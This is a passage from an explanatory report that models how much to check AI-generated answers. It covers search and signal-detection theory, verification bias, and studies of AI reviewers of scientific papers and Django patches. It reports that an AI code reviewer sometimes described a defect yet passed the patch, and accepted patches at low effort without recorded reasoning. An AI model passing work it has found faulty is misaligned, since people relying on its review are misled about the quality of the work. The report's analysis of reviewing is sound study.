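The exponential law describes a search that returns to the same places by chance. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) compares it with an orderly search by an observer who sees everything within a fixed range. With enough effort to cover the area once, the orderly search always finds the target, while the random one finds it only 63% of the time. The guide treats the random curve as a lower bound for organized searches.

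Someone who checks an answer line by line and catches every error in the lines they read would also do better than the exponential law predicts. Each second of checking is equally useful, so they should check everything or nothing. In the running example, if reading the whole answer takes two minutes, checking everything would save 7 minutes per answer.

*A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search* (Drury and Chi, 1995) reports an experiment in which ten students inspected printed circuit boards. They searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, as the researchers' economic model recommended. The researchers also varied the costs and how often boards were faulty, but when there was a single fault to look for, only the type of fault affected how long the students searched. The students may still have been right, because a small change in the error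 rate need not change the best number of complete scans.

In real checking, the miss rate could also fall more slowly than the exponential law predicts. *NOVA* (2026), on the limits of AI in discovering knowledge, models the miss rate as a power of checking effort, so each doubling of effort reduces misses by the same proportion. If doubling the effort halves the miss rate, a miss rate of 37% after two minutes falls to 9% after eight, compared with 2% under the exponential law. Under the power law, the escaped-error rate depends on q again.

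Lijo found the same when the chance of spotting an error rises or falls during the search. The best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escaped-error rate changes as the AI improves. The formulas also assume that the user always checks for the full time, but this assumption matters less. A sensible user would stop on finding an error, which would lower the escaped-error rate in the running example from 2.2% to 2.0%.

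### Errors the checker could never recognize

The exponential law implies that a patient checker eventually finds every error. But checking the arithmetic for an hour won't reveal that a source is out of date. Let D be the share of errors that the checker could recognize with unlimited time. The detection rate is then D(1 − exp(−t/κ)), and the two formulas become

t* = κ ln(Dq(L − r)/κ)

escaped errors = q(1 − D) + κ/(L − r)

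With D = 0.8, the best check takes 2.6 minutes, and 4.2% of answers are escaped errors (2.0% + 2.2%). More time can reduce only the 2.2%. The best check is slightly shorter than before because there are fewer errors to find.

A long check could badly mislead a user who doesn't know about this ceiling. After ten minutes without finding anything wrong, they might expect about 0.07% of answers to be escaped errors, as the simple law predicts. The actual figure would be about 2.05%, or 30 times as high.

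Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, suggests one source of such ceilings. In forty readings, AI models from six families never flagged 32 of 110 faulty programs. Two model raters later judged that for 25 of those 32, the written specification didn't settle what the program should have done. If the raters were right, the reviewing models often lacked the information they needed, and more time with the same material would have helped little.

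*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the same kind of curve, including the ceiling, to model a workplace where AI drafts wait for human review. (Its κ is a rate, the inverse of the κ used here.) The paper finds that when the queue is long, reviewers rationally check less, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others.

In the running example with D = 0.8, suppose each minute of the reviewer's time counts as two because other work is waiting. If each escaped error still takes someone else 100 minutes to fix, the best checking time falls from 2.6 minutes to 0.9, and the escaped-error rate rises from 4.2% to 7.0%. But if the same busy reviewer has to fix the escaped errors, those 100 minutes also count double, and the best checking time stays at 2.6 minutes. An employer who wants careful review during busy periods therefore has a reason to make reviewers responsible for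 fixing the errors they miss.

### New evidence and rereading

In the search law, a checker either sees an error or doesn't. Signal detection theory instead treats each look as a noisy measurement that makes the checker more or less suspicious. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use this approach with a fixed false-alarm rate. In their model, the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the squares of d′ add up across independent sources of evidence:

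d′² = d′₁² + d′₂² + …

The original check in the running example has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a miss rate of 30% and a d′ of 2.17. Twice as much independent evidence raises d′ to 3.07 and lowers the miss rate to 7.7%. Four times as much doubles d′ to 4.34 and lowers the miss rate to about 0.4%.

Rereading an answer can correct a lapse of attention, but it rarely supplies independent evidence, so even four readings are unlikely to catch almost every error. A reader who doesn't know that a standard has changed won't learn that from a second reading, and someone who misunderstood the question will probably judge the answer by the same misunderstanding again.

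Suppose that in the Gaussian model, half of the noise (measured by variance) is the same in every reading and the other half is new each time. Four readings then leave a miss rate of about 14%, and no number of readings can bring it below 7.7%.

AI checkers can have the same problem. One model that Dong ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, gave the same verdict every time on all but three of the 110 faulty programs. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) hypothesizes that a second review in the same session may change which errors a model finds more than how many it finds.

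Running a calculation, opening the original source or asking someone with different knowledge is more likely to add independent evidence. According to Gan and Gan, measuring d′ for people alone, the tool alone and both together can show whether the tool adds such evidence. In their hypothetical example, people alone detect 50.0% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, for a d′ of 1.645. A tool with a d′ of 2.5 should raise the combined d′ to √(1.645² + 2.5²) = 2.99 and the detection rate to 91.1%. A lower result would mean the two sources overlap or people aren't making full use of the tool, perhaps because they defer to it. If the tool only outputs "pass" or "flag", the loss of detail could also explain part of the shortfall.

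The Gaussian model also implies that a user who gives up because the first minute of checking found little may be stopping too early. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, evidence with a d′ of 1 detects 9% of errors. Twice as much evidence detects 18%, and three times as much detects 28%, so returns increase slightly at first.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

The stopping rule requires the user to know the error rate. Suppose the true rate is m times what the user believes, but the user still does some checking. Under the exponential law, Lijo shows that the mistake loses

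κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per answer. In the running example, a user who believes that 5% of answers are wrong, when 10% are, checks for 1.6 minutes instead of 3.0. The escaped-error rate doubles to 4.4%, and the net loss is 0.6 minutes. A user who believes that 20% are wrong loses only 0.4, so it is better to err on the side of distrust.

The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment, which the second section introduced, was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of the nine-figure drafts contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up lines in the original filings, and Lijo used the number of lookups as a measure of effort. With 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort, the results were:

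| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup was the most useful, partly because the reviewer chose well where to look, landing on the wrong figure about twice as often as a random lookup would have. An exponential curve with κ at about 3.1 lookups fitted slightly better than a straight line, but four points are too few to establish the shape of a curve. Nine lookups also covered every line, so the reviewer eventually caught everything, whereas an exponential curve only approaches complete detection.

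Next, Lijo let the reviewer choose how much to check. In the instructions, a lookup took 3 minutes and an escaped error lost 600, so a full check was worth its 27 minutes if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The reviewer checked either everything or nothing, which wasn't always best. At an error rate of 5%, checking nothing loses 30 minutes on average and checking everything takes 27. With the detection rate from the table, a single lookup takes about 23, including the time lost to errors it misses.

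Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the actual figure was 30%, and the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Based on the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the understated error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes through errors.

In another 40 reviews, Lijo gave the same false figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This instruction lowered the share of drafts that went out with a wrong figure only from 22.5% to 17.5%. In 26 of these reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. All 16 escaped errors in the two misinformed groups came from reviews that never looked at a line that would have exposed the error. Whenever the reviewer looked at such a line, it corrected the figure. The errors therefore escaped because the reviewer checked too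 little, and better judgment about the evidence wouldn't have prevented them.

The experiment tested one model and no people, but Lijo also discusses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Too much trust in the AI would produce this pattern, but as Lijo points out, so would checking very little because little was at stake. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

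### Review time as a cap on speed

The time spent checking also limits how much faster AI can make a job, as in Lijo's cap on GPT-5's speed-up in GDPval. On the tasks in question, experts took 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review someone else's, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. The cap is therefore

404 / (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.6

An instant draft would raise this only to 3.7. In these figures, the estimate of an expert's review time is the time graders spent on GDPval's outputs. People checking work in their own jobs might be faster or slower.

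Reviewing for half as long would raise the cap to 6.8, but more errors would get through. If the exponential law held and the full review caught 90% of errors, the shorter one would catch 68%.

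## How often people and automated checkers miss errors, and how this is measured

The running example's detection rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 5% are made up. To measure these rates for a real checker, researchers need a set of answers and a record of which ones are wrong, called an answer key. Many studies measure only one of the two rates, and answer keys contain mistakes too.

### Planted errors

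The simplest way to get a set of known errors is to plant them in material that seems correct, as Li and Hai did with optimization models and Panda did with financial statements. Researchers can then count how many of the planted errors a checker finds.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. If someone changes a number in a paper's abstract, the original number is usually still in the results, and a careful reader can notice the contradiction without knowing the subject. A scientist who has misunderstood a method will probably describe it wrongly throughout, which leaves no such contradiction. Planted errors can also look out of place, like the decimals among whole millions in Panda's altered statements. Finally, authors have presumably corrected many of their obvious errors before a paper is finished, so the natural errors that remain are harder to find.

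Other planted errors are unusually hard to find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in recent scientific papers. In one paper they changed 14.3%, a figure quoted from earlier research, to 16.5%, which a reviewer might notice only by opening the cited work. An edit can even remove the only evidence of the error, so that no reviewer could detect it. To rule this out, Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, made sure that for each of the 145 planted errors, the manuscript still contained evidence against it.

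Planting errors makes it easier to measure a checker's detection rate, d, than its false-alarm rate, f. Real papers also contain mistakes that nobody planted, and flagging one of them isn't a false alarm. To measure f, researchers therefore have to judge whether each flag on text without a planted error is correct.

Using natural errors avoids the artificiality of planted ones, but someone has to find them first, and how they are found determines which errors the study includes. If the researchers find errors by reading, the answer key will lack the errors that readers tend to miss. A checker that tends to miss the same errors will then seem to detect a larger share than it really does.

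### Confirming only the flags

A company that uses a check will often investigate only the flagged answers and use the rest. Its records then show how many flags were right, but not how many errors the check missed.

In the running example, the company investigates 115 flags and finds 70 errors, so it can correctly conclude that the precision of the flags is 61%. But those 70 are the only errors it knows of, and the check flagged all of them, so the detection rate appears to be 100%.

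Investigating some passed answers as well helps only if the company allows for how few it looked at. Suppose it investigates all 115 flagged answers and a random one in 15 of the passed ones:

| | Investigated | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 115 of 115 | 70 | 45 |
| Passed answers | 59 of 885 | 2 | 57 |

Adding up the rows would give a detection rate of 70/72, or 97%, and a false-alarm rate of 45/102, or 44%. Both are far too high, because the company was 15 times as likely to investigate a flagged answer as a passed one. Each passed answer in the sample stands for 15, so the company should multiply the second row by 15. This gives 30 wrong and 855 correct passed answers, which bring the rates to their true values of 70% and 5%.

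Statisticians call the distortion verification bias. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the need to correct for it back to Begg and Greenes (1983). It also cites Tenenbein (1970), who worked out how many items to measure with a cheap, fallible test and how many with an exact one.

The corrected estimate is right on average but imprecise, because it rests on only two errors in 59 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the residual error rate runs from 0.4% to 11.7%, so the detection rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 95%. To measure d well, the company would have to devote much of its audit to passed answers, even though nearly all of them will be correct.

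### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose an answer key wrongly lists 18 of the 900 correct answers as errors. A perfect checker would flag the 100 real errors and pass those 18, so its measured detection rate would be 100/118, or 85%. The measured rate for the check in the running example would fall from 70% to about 60%. If the key instead leaves out 20 of the 30 errors that this check misses, its measured rate would rise to 70/80, or 88%.

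In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked AI models to review 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests. To score the reviews, the researchers counted a patch as wrong if it failed a stricter set of tests.

After collecting the reviews, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. They relabeled eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. In seven of the eight, the stricter test had required a detail that nobody had asked for, such as the name of a helper function. Under the corrected labels, the same verdicts from the strongest reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, gave a detection rate of 55% instead of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 17%.

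Rechecking every label was important because if only the cases where the reviewer disagreed with the key had been rechecked, every correction would have been in the reviewer's favor. But the corrections were still made after the verdicts were in, so the verdicts could have influenced the corrections.

### From a flag rate to an error rate

Once d and f are known, a user can estimate the error rate of a new batch from the share of answers that the check flags. Some flags are detected errors and others are false alarms:

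flag rate = qd + (1 − q)f = f + q(d − f)

Solving for q gives

q = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

In the running example, the flag rate is 11.5%, so the error rate q is 6.5/65, or 10%. If the check flags 18% of the next batch, q is 13/65, or 20%, so the error rate has doubled while the flag rate has risen by just over half. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

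The formula requires a checker that flags wrong answers more often than correct ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If d and f are equal, the flag rate is the same whatever the error rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when d is only slightly higher than f. In the running example, one extra percentage point of flags raises the estimated error rate by 1.5 points. With d = 20% and f = 5%, the same change would raise the estimate by 6.7 points.

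*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of about this quality, a language model monitoring AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation. The judge caught roughly 20% of the known kinds of error. If it flags 10% of the agents' turns, the true error rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact detection rate and the assumed false-alarm rate. The paper treats these figures as a rough illustration, because it measured detection by kind of error and the formula needs a detection rate per turn. It also warns that a flag rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true error rate. The formula would give a low error rate, but that estimate is sound only if the judge detects errors in the new batch as often as it detected those it was tested on.

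The corrected error rate is also only as precise as the measured detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose the 70% detection rate came from a test in which the check flagged 14 of 20 errors. The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 46% to 88%, so a flag rate of 11.5% could mean an error rate anywhere from 8% to 16%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore recommends measuring both rates on a sample with human labels and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected error rate.

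A confidence interval can't show whether d and f have changed since they were measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, to estimate how many pairs were similar. It had measured its classifier's rates on 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper says it is plausible but untested that the same rates apply to those comparisons. Sometimes the result itself shows that something has changed. If the check in the running example flagged only 4% of a large batch, the formula would give an error rate of −1.5%, which suggests that the false-alarm rate is no longer 5%.

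### What a clean audit rules out

As the second section mentioned, it takes about 75 answers in a row without an error to show that the error rate is below 3.9%. More generally, if the true rate is q, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about exp(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, because exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. An audit of n answers that finds no errors is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any error rate up to about

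q = 3/n

If an auditor checks n answers and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The limit is 3% after 100 clean audits and 1% after 300. This rule assumes that the auditor picks answers at random and never misses an error. If the auditor detects only a share d of errors, the limit rises to 3/(nd). The check in the running example detects 70% of errors, so the limit after 100 passes is 4.3%.

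The same rule applies to false alarms. In Panda's test, Claude Sonnet 4 raised none on 43 unaltered financial statements, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, if 2% of statements contained an error and the model detected 79% of them, only about 19% of its flags would be correct. Li and Hai's tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models, so their false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.9%.

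### Physicians and teachers

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested whether primary care physicians notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages (summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Twenty physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed any given error. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, though one caught all four.

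Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained errors. The errors were a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and only five noticed the diabetic emergency. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

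The study estimated d at about one-third, but the published summaries give no false-alarm rate. That rate would have been hard to measure, because a doctor who rewords a correct draft may only want it to sound friendlier. The estimate of d also depends heavily on which four errors the researchers chose.

Even without f, the net-value formula gives an upper limit. With the running example's figures and no false alarms at all, a check like the physicians' would be worth

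V = 0.1 × 0.333 × 90 − 2 = 1.0 minute per answer

If the physicians wrongly reworked more than 11% of the correct drafts, at 10 minutes each, the check would save no time overall. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty. At that error rate and under these time assumptions, writing every reply from scratch would take less time on average than reviewing drafts this way, once the time lost to missed errors is included. But the researchers chose the 22%, and errors in real drafts may be rarer. Counting a missed error as 100 lost minutes also greatly understates the harm of missing a blood clot.

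People in Irons and colleagues' experiment did much better than the physicians, detecting 74% of wrong answers when they could open the full article. They only had to judge whether each answer was right, while the physicians also had to prepare replies to send. This may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also used very different errors.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people correct a mistake less when they think an AI made it. The researchers gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work, a list showing which of its five parts were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had set the grade, then asked what grade they would give.

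When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the correct grade on average if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. The raw difference is about 14%, but the paper's headline figure is 22%, from a regression that estimated the difference at 0.30 points. When the grade was too lenient, it made no significant difference who they thought had set it.

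This experiment measured neither d nor f. The average gap of 1.39 points could mean that nearly half the teachers left the harsh grade at 5 and the rest corrected it fully, or that every teacher raised it about halfway. Because every grade was wrong, false alarms were impossible.

The experiment shows that people can leave an error in place even when they have everything they need to correct it. Dolan (2026) points out in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the list made the right grade fairly easy to work out. The teachers also rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but this distrust didn't make them correct it more. The effect could be larger or smaller with real student work, where the right grade is debatable.

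### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Zubeldia and colleagues tested 12 AI reviewers on 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three faulty copies of each paper, planting 357 errors in all. Nearly every copy had four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third.

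The table gives average detection rates. It leaves out two small open models that found fewer than 3% of the errors.

| Field and type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: citations | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Astrophysics: numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Astrophysics: mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Astrophysics: general | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| Machine learning: citations | 22% | 31% | 52% |
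| Machine learning: numbers | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Machine learning: mathematics | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Machine learning: general | 71% | 45% | 81% |

In the astrophysics papers, the reviewers missed three-quarters of even the blatant citation errors, such as a claim that reverses what the cited paper found. Among the general errors, they caught a smaller share of the clear ones than of the subtle or blatant ones. This is because the subtle errors were mostly typos and similar slips, which language models spot easily, while the clear ones included methods that didn't match the results and references to evidence that didn't exist.

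Reviewers also differed greatly. When asked only for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37% and Claude's to 53%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

The instructions mattered even more for Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. With the short request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied, finding 29% of the errors. With the detailed instructions and the same tools, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the same papers and found 61%.

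It could fetch the cited papers but never did. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, is required to download and read them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the next best reviewer. In machine learning this step gave no advantage, probably because the models had already learned more of the literature in training. A detection rate may therefore not apply if the model, its instructions, its tools or the kind of error changes.

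The study also reports a "false-positive rate", which is the share of flags on the unaltered papers that turned out to be clearly false. For Skepthical in astrophysics it was 2.8%, or three of 106 flags. This rate is different from f, which can't be calculated without knowing how many correct statements the system could have flagged. Despite the low rate, the system raised about seven flags per unaltered paper. Most of them pointed to real flaws, many presumably minor. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger reviewers, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

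A panel of three language models decided which planted errors each review had found. One researcher repeated this for one paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high. The models that judged the general flags on unaltered papers agreed with one another much less often, so the false-positive figures are less certain than the detection rates.

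Alharbi's study measured only d, for two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models found 12% of the planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. In the ordinary reviews, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

#### Errors in published papers

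In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for naturally occurring errors in 2,500 published AI papers. Their checker uses GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables, and then to remove doubtful ones. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

The researchers examined 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Examining flags couldn't show how many errors the checker had missed, so they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had written themselves. The checker found 60% of them, ranging from 67% of errors in mathematics to 54% of wrong cross-references. The study measured precision and d, but not f.

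Together, the two figures give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes. The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper, and 83% of them, or about 3.9, were right. If these are 60% of all the mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. However, the 83% was measured on natural mistakes and the 60% on planted ones. Natural mistakes may well be harder to find in papers that have passed peer review, and if so, the true number is higher. The 60 papers also weren't typical, because the researchers chose only papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake.

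### AI code reviewers

Shen and colleagues measured both d and f on naturally occurring errors. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 patches at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests but had no internet access. With the corrected labels, 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct.

The last column shows the minutes saved per patch compared with using every patch unchecked, before subtracting the time the check takes. It uses the times from the running example and an error rate of 10%.

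| Reviewer and effort | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Price per review | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | 4.4 cents | 2.4 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 53% | 6% | 9.5 cents | 4.2 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | 12.0 cents | 4.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 35% | 6% | 2.3 cents | 2.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 40% | 9% | 2.7 cents | 2.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% | 4.7 cents | 3.8 |
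| Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% | 0.2 cents | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 36% | 20% | 0.4 cents | 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | 0.8 cents | 3.4 |

For Opus at high effort, the full formula is

V = 0.1 × 0.545 × 90 − 0.9 × 0.057 × 10 − c = 4.4 − c

The reviews would save 4.4 minutes per patch before subtracting c, the time a person spends on each check. If c were two minutes, the net saving would be 2.4 minutes. But the review runs by itself in less than a minute, so c may be close to zero. With the original answer key, the same reviews would have seemed to save only about 2.6 minutes per patch before subtracting c.

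The time a check takes can also decide whether to use it. By the researchers' count, about 17% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter ones. Under the running example's assumptions, redoing every patch takes 10 minutes per patch. A review by Opus at high effort that takes none of a person's time lowers the average to 9.0 minutes, including the time lost to missed errors. If the review took two minutes of someone's time, the average would be 11.0 minutes, and redoing every patch would be better.

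More effort clearly helped Opus, and this was the part of the study the researchers had registered in advance. At high effort it caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed one that it had caught at low effort. It caught one more wrong patch at high effort than at medium. The false-alarm rates are less certain, because only 35 patches were correct. Two false alarms out of 35 are compatible with a rate from about 2% to 19%.

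A reviewer can also have a low false-alarm rate by barely checking the work, because accepting everything raises no false alarms. At low effort, Opus accepted 12 correct patches and 6 wrong ones without recording any reasoning, and no review without recorded reasoning ended in a rejection.

These detection rates are for errors that one set of tests had already missed. The reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the errors in a batch that also included obviously broken patches. But a team that runs its tests before review will mostly be left with the errors that are harder to spot, so the lower rates are more relevant to it.

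It is also debatable how many of the misses were real. In a later analysis, Opus judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request didn't require the behavior that the stricter test checked. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect but passed the patch anyway, and some of these reviewers may have reasonably decided that the defect didn't matter. But Opus was one of the models being tested, and no person checked its judgments.

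The rates might also differ for new code. Opus could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from memory, and this seems to have made it a worse reviewer. At high effort, it detected 43% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it had fully memorized, and 69% of the other wrong patches. It may have accepted patches that looked like the memorized fix, although those problems may have been harder to review.

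### Formal proofs

A formal proof checker such as Lean tests the steps of a proof, but not whether the formal statement is the intended one. It therefore misses almost no invalid steps, but it never detects a wrong statement that has a valid proof. If an AI submits only proofs that Lean has already accepted, all the remaining errors are in the statements, and running Lean again detects none of them.

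Skepthical has the same problem with ordinary mathematics. It uses computer algebra to check that one equation follows from another, but as Zubeldia and colleagues note, a derivation can be consistent and still start from a wrong equation. One of their planted errors replaced 1/(1 − v²) with 1/√(1 − v²) in a standard formula from relativity. If the rest of a paper followed from the altered formula, all the algebra would be correct. Skepthical therefore has a language model compare each starting equation with its usual form. This comparison can miss errors and raise false alarms even when the algebra program makes no mistakes.

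## What a second check adds

A second check is useful if it catches wrong answers that the first one missed. If both checks miss mostly the same errors, the second takes time and raises false alarms but catches few additional errors.

### When either check can flag an answer

Suppose the user in the running example runs two checks, each with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and handles an answer if either check flags it. If the results are independent, a wrong answer passes both checks 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the pair detects 91% of errors. A correct answer passes both 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the pair's false-alarm rate is 9.75%.

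Independence is a strong assumption, because it means the second check catches 70% of even the errors the first missed. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 wrong answers contain errors that neither check can detect. Each check still catches 70 errors, so it must catch 87.5% of the other 80. Together, the checks miss 12.5% × 12.5% of those 80, or about one error, plus all 20 undetectable ones. The pair therefore detects about 79% of errors, and no number of checks like these can detect more than 80%.

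| Checks | Detection rate if independent | Residual error rate | Detection rate with shared misses | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3.4% | 70% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 91% | 1.1% | 79% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.3% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% | 3.6% |

If the checks all miss the same errors, an answer that has passed ten checks is more likely to be wrong than one that has passed a single check. Assuming that the checks raise false alarms independently, each extra check wrongly flags another 5% of the remaining correct answers, but it catches none of the 20 undetectable errors. A user who wrongly assumes that the misses are also independent will believe that 1.1% of the answers that pass two checks are wrong, when the true figure is 2.5%.

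Most pairs of checks probably fall between these two cases. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) gives each error its own chance of getting past a check. The errors that get past one check are mostly the ones that are harder to catch, so each further check catches a smaller share of what is left. In Han's main example, a check catches 70% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. A second check catches 49% of the errors that the first one missed, and a third catches 38% of those still left. If half the answers are wrong at the start, 4.7% of those that pass five checks are still wrong, about 20 times the share expected if the checks were independent. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the correlation for real checkers is an open question.

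### The value of checking again

The user needs to run the second check only on answers that passed the first, because the others already need handling. Its net value per original answer is

V₂ = q(1 − d)d₂(L − r) − (1 − q)(1 − f)f₂r − pc

Here d₂ is the share of the errors the first check missed that the second check catches, f₂ is the share of the correct answers the first check passed that the second check flags, and p is the share of all answers that passed the first check.

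In the running example, 885 of 1,000 answers pass the first check, and 30 of them are wrong. An independent second check catches 21 of the 30, which saves 1,890 minutes. It also raises about 43 false alarms, which waste 428 minutes, and takes 1,770 minutes to run. Overall, it loses about 0.3 minutes per answer, even though the checks are independent. This is because the check is worth running only if at least 3.9% of answers are wrong, as the second section showed, and the first check has already reduced the error rate to 3.4%.

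If a wrong answer wastes 200 minutes instead of 100, the independent second check saves a net 1.8 minutes per answer. The second check that shares misses with the first catches only about nine of the remaining 30 errors and loses a net 0.5 minutes per answer. A second check that takes two minutes per answer has to catch 39% of the errors the first one missed to break even when a wrong answer wastes 200 minutes, and 81% when it wastes 100.

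A second check that tends to miss the same errors as the first is never the best option, however much time a wrong answer wastes. It beats a single check only if a wrong answer wastes more than 261 minutes, and above that point redoing every answer takes less time than either. An independent second check is the best of these options when a wrong answer wastes between about 115 and 494 minutes.

Suppose the second check takes none of the user's time, as when a model runs it automatically. With L back at 100, the independent check then gains 1.5 minutes per answer, and the one with shared misses gains 0.4. False alarms still take time to handle.

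A user who can adjust the first check should try making it stricter before adding another. On the curve of operating points in the fourth section, the strict setting detects 86% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 14%. With L = 200, switching to it gains 2.3 minutes per answer, more than the independent second check does, and takes no extra checking time. After that switch, adding a second two-minute check at the original setting would lose about 0.1 minutes.

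### When both checks must flag

The user could instead run the second check only on flagged answers and act on an answer only if both checks flag it. If the checks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the detection rate falls from 70% to 49%.

In the running example, confirming flags with a second check loses more time than it saves. Confirming the 115 flags takes 230 minutes and avoids 43 false alarms, which saves 428 minutes. But it also dismisses 21 correct flags, which loses 1,890 minutes. Overall, the user loses 1.7 minutes more per answer than with one check. Confirmation would save time only if each false alarm wasted more than about 50 minutes.

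Requiring both checks to flag an output is better when false alarms do a lot of harm or when errors are so rare that almost every flag is false. Accepting a flag from either check is better when missed errors cause most of the harm. For example, a conference might look more closely at a citation after any suspicious sign but require stronger evidence before accusing an author. The choice between these rules can matter more than the checks themselves, as it did for the database searches that Kim and colleagues compared.

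Confirmation does less harm when the two checks miss the same errors, because they then tend to catch the same ones too. In the example with 20 undetectable errors, both checks flag 61% of wrong answers, compared with 49% if their misses were independent. Shared false alarms make confirmation less useful, because the second check will confirm the first check's mistakes.

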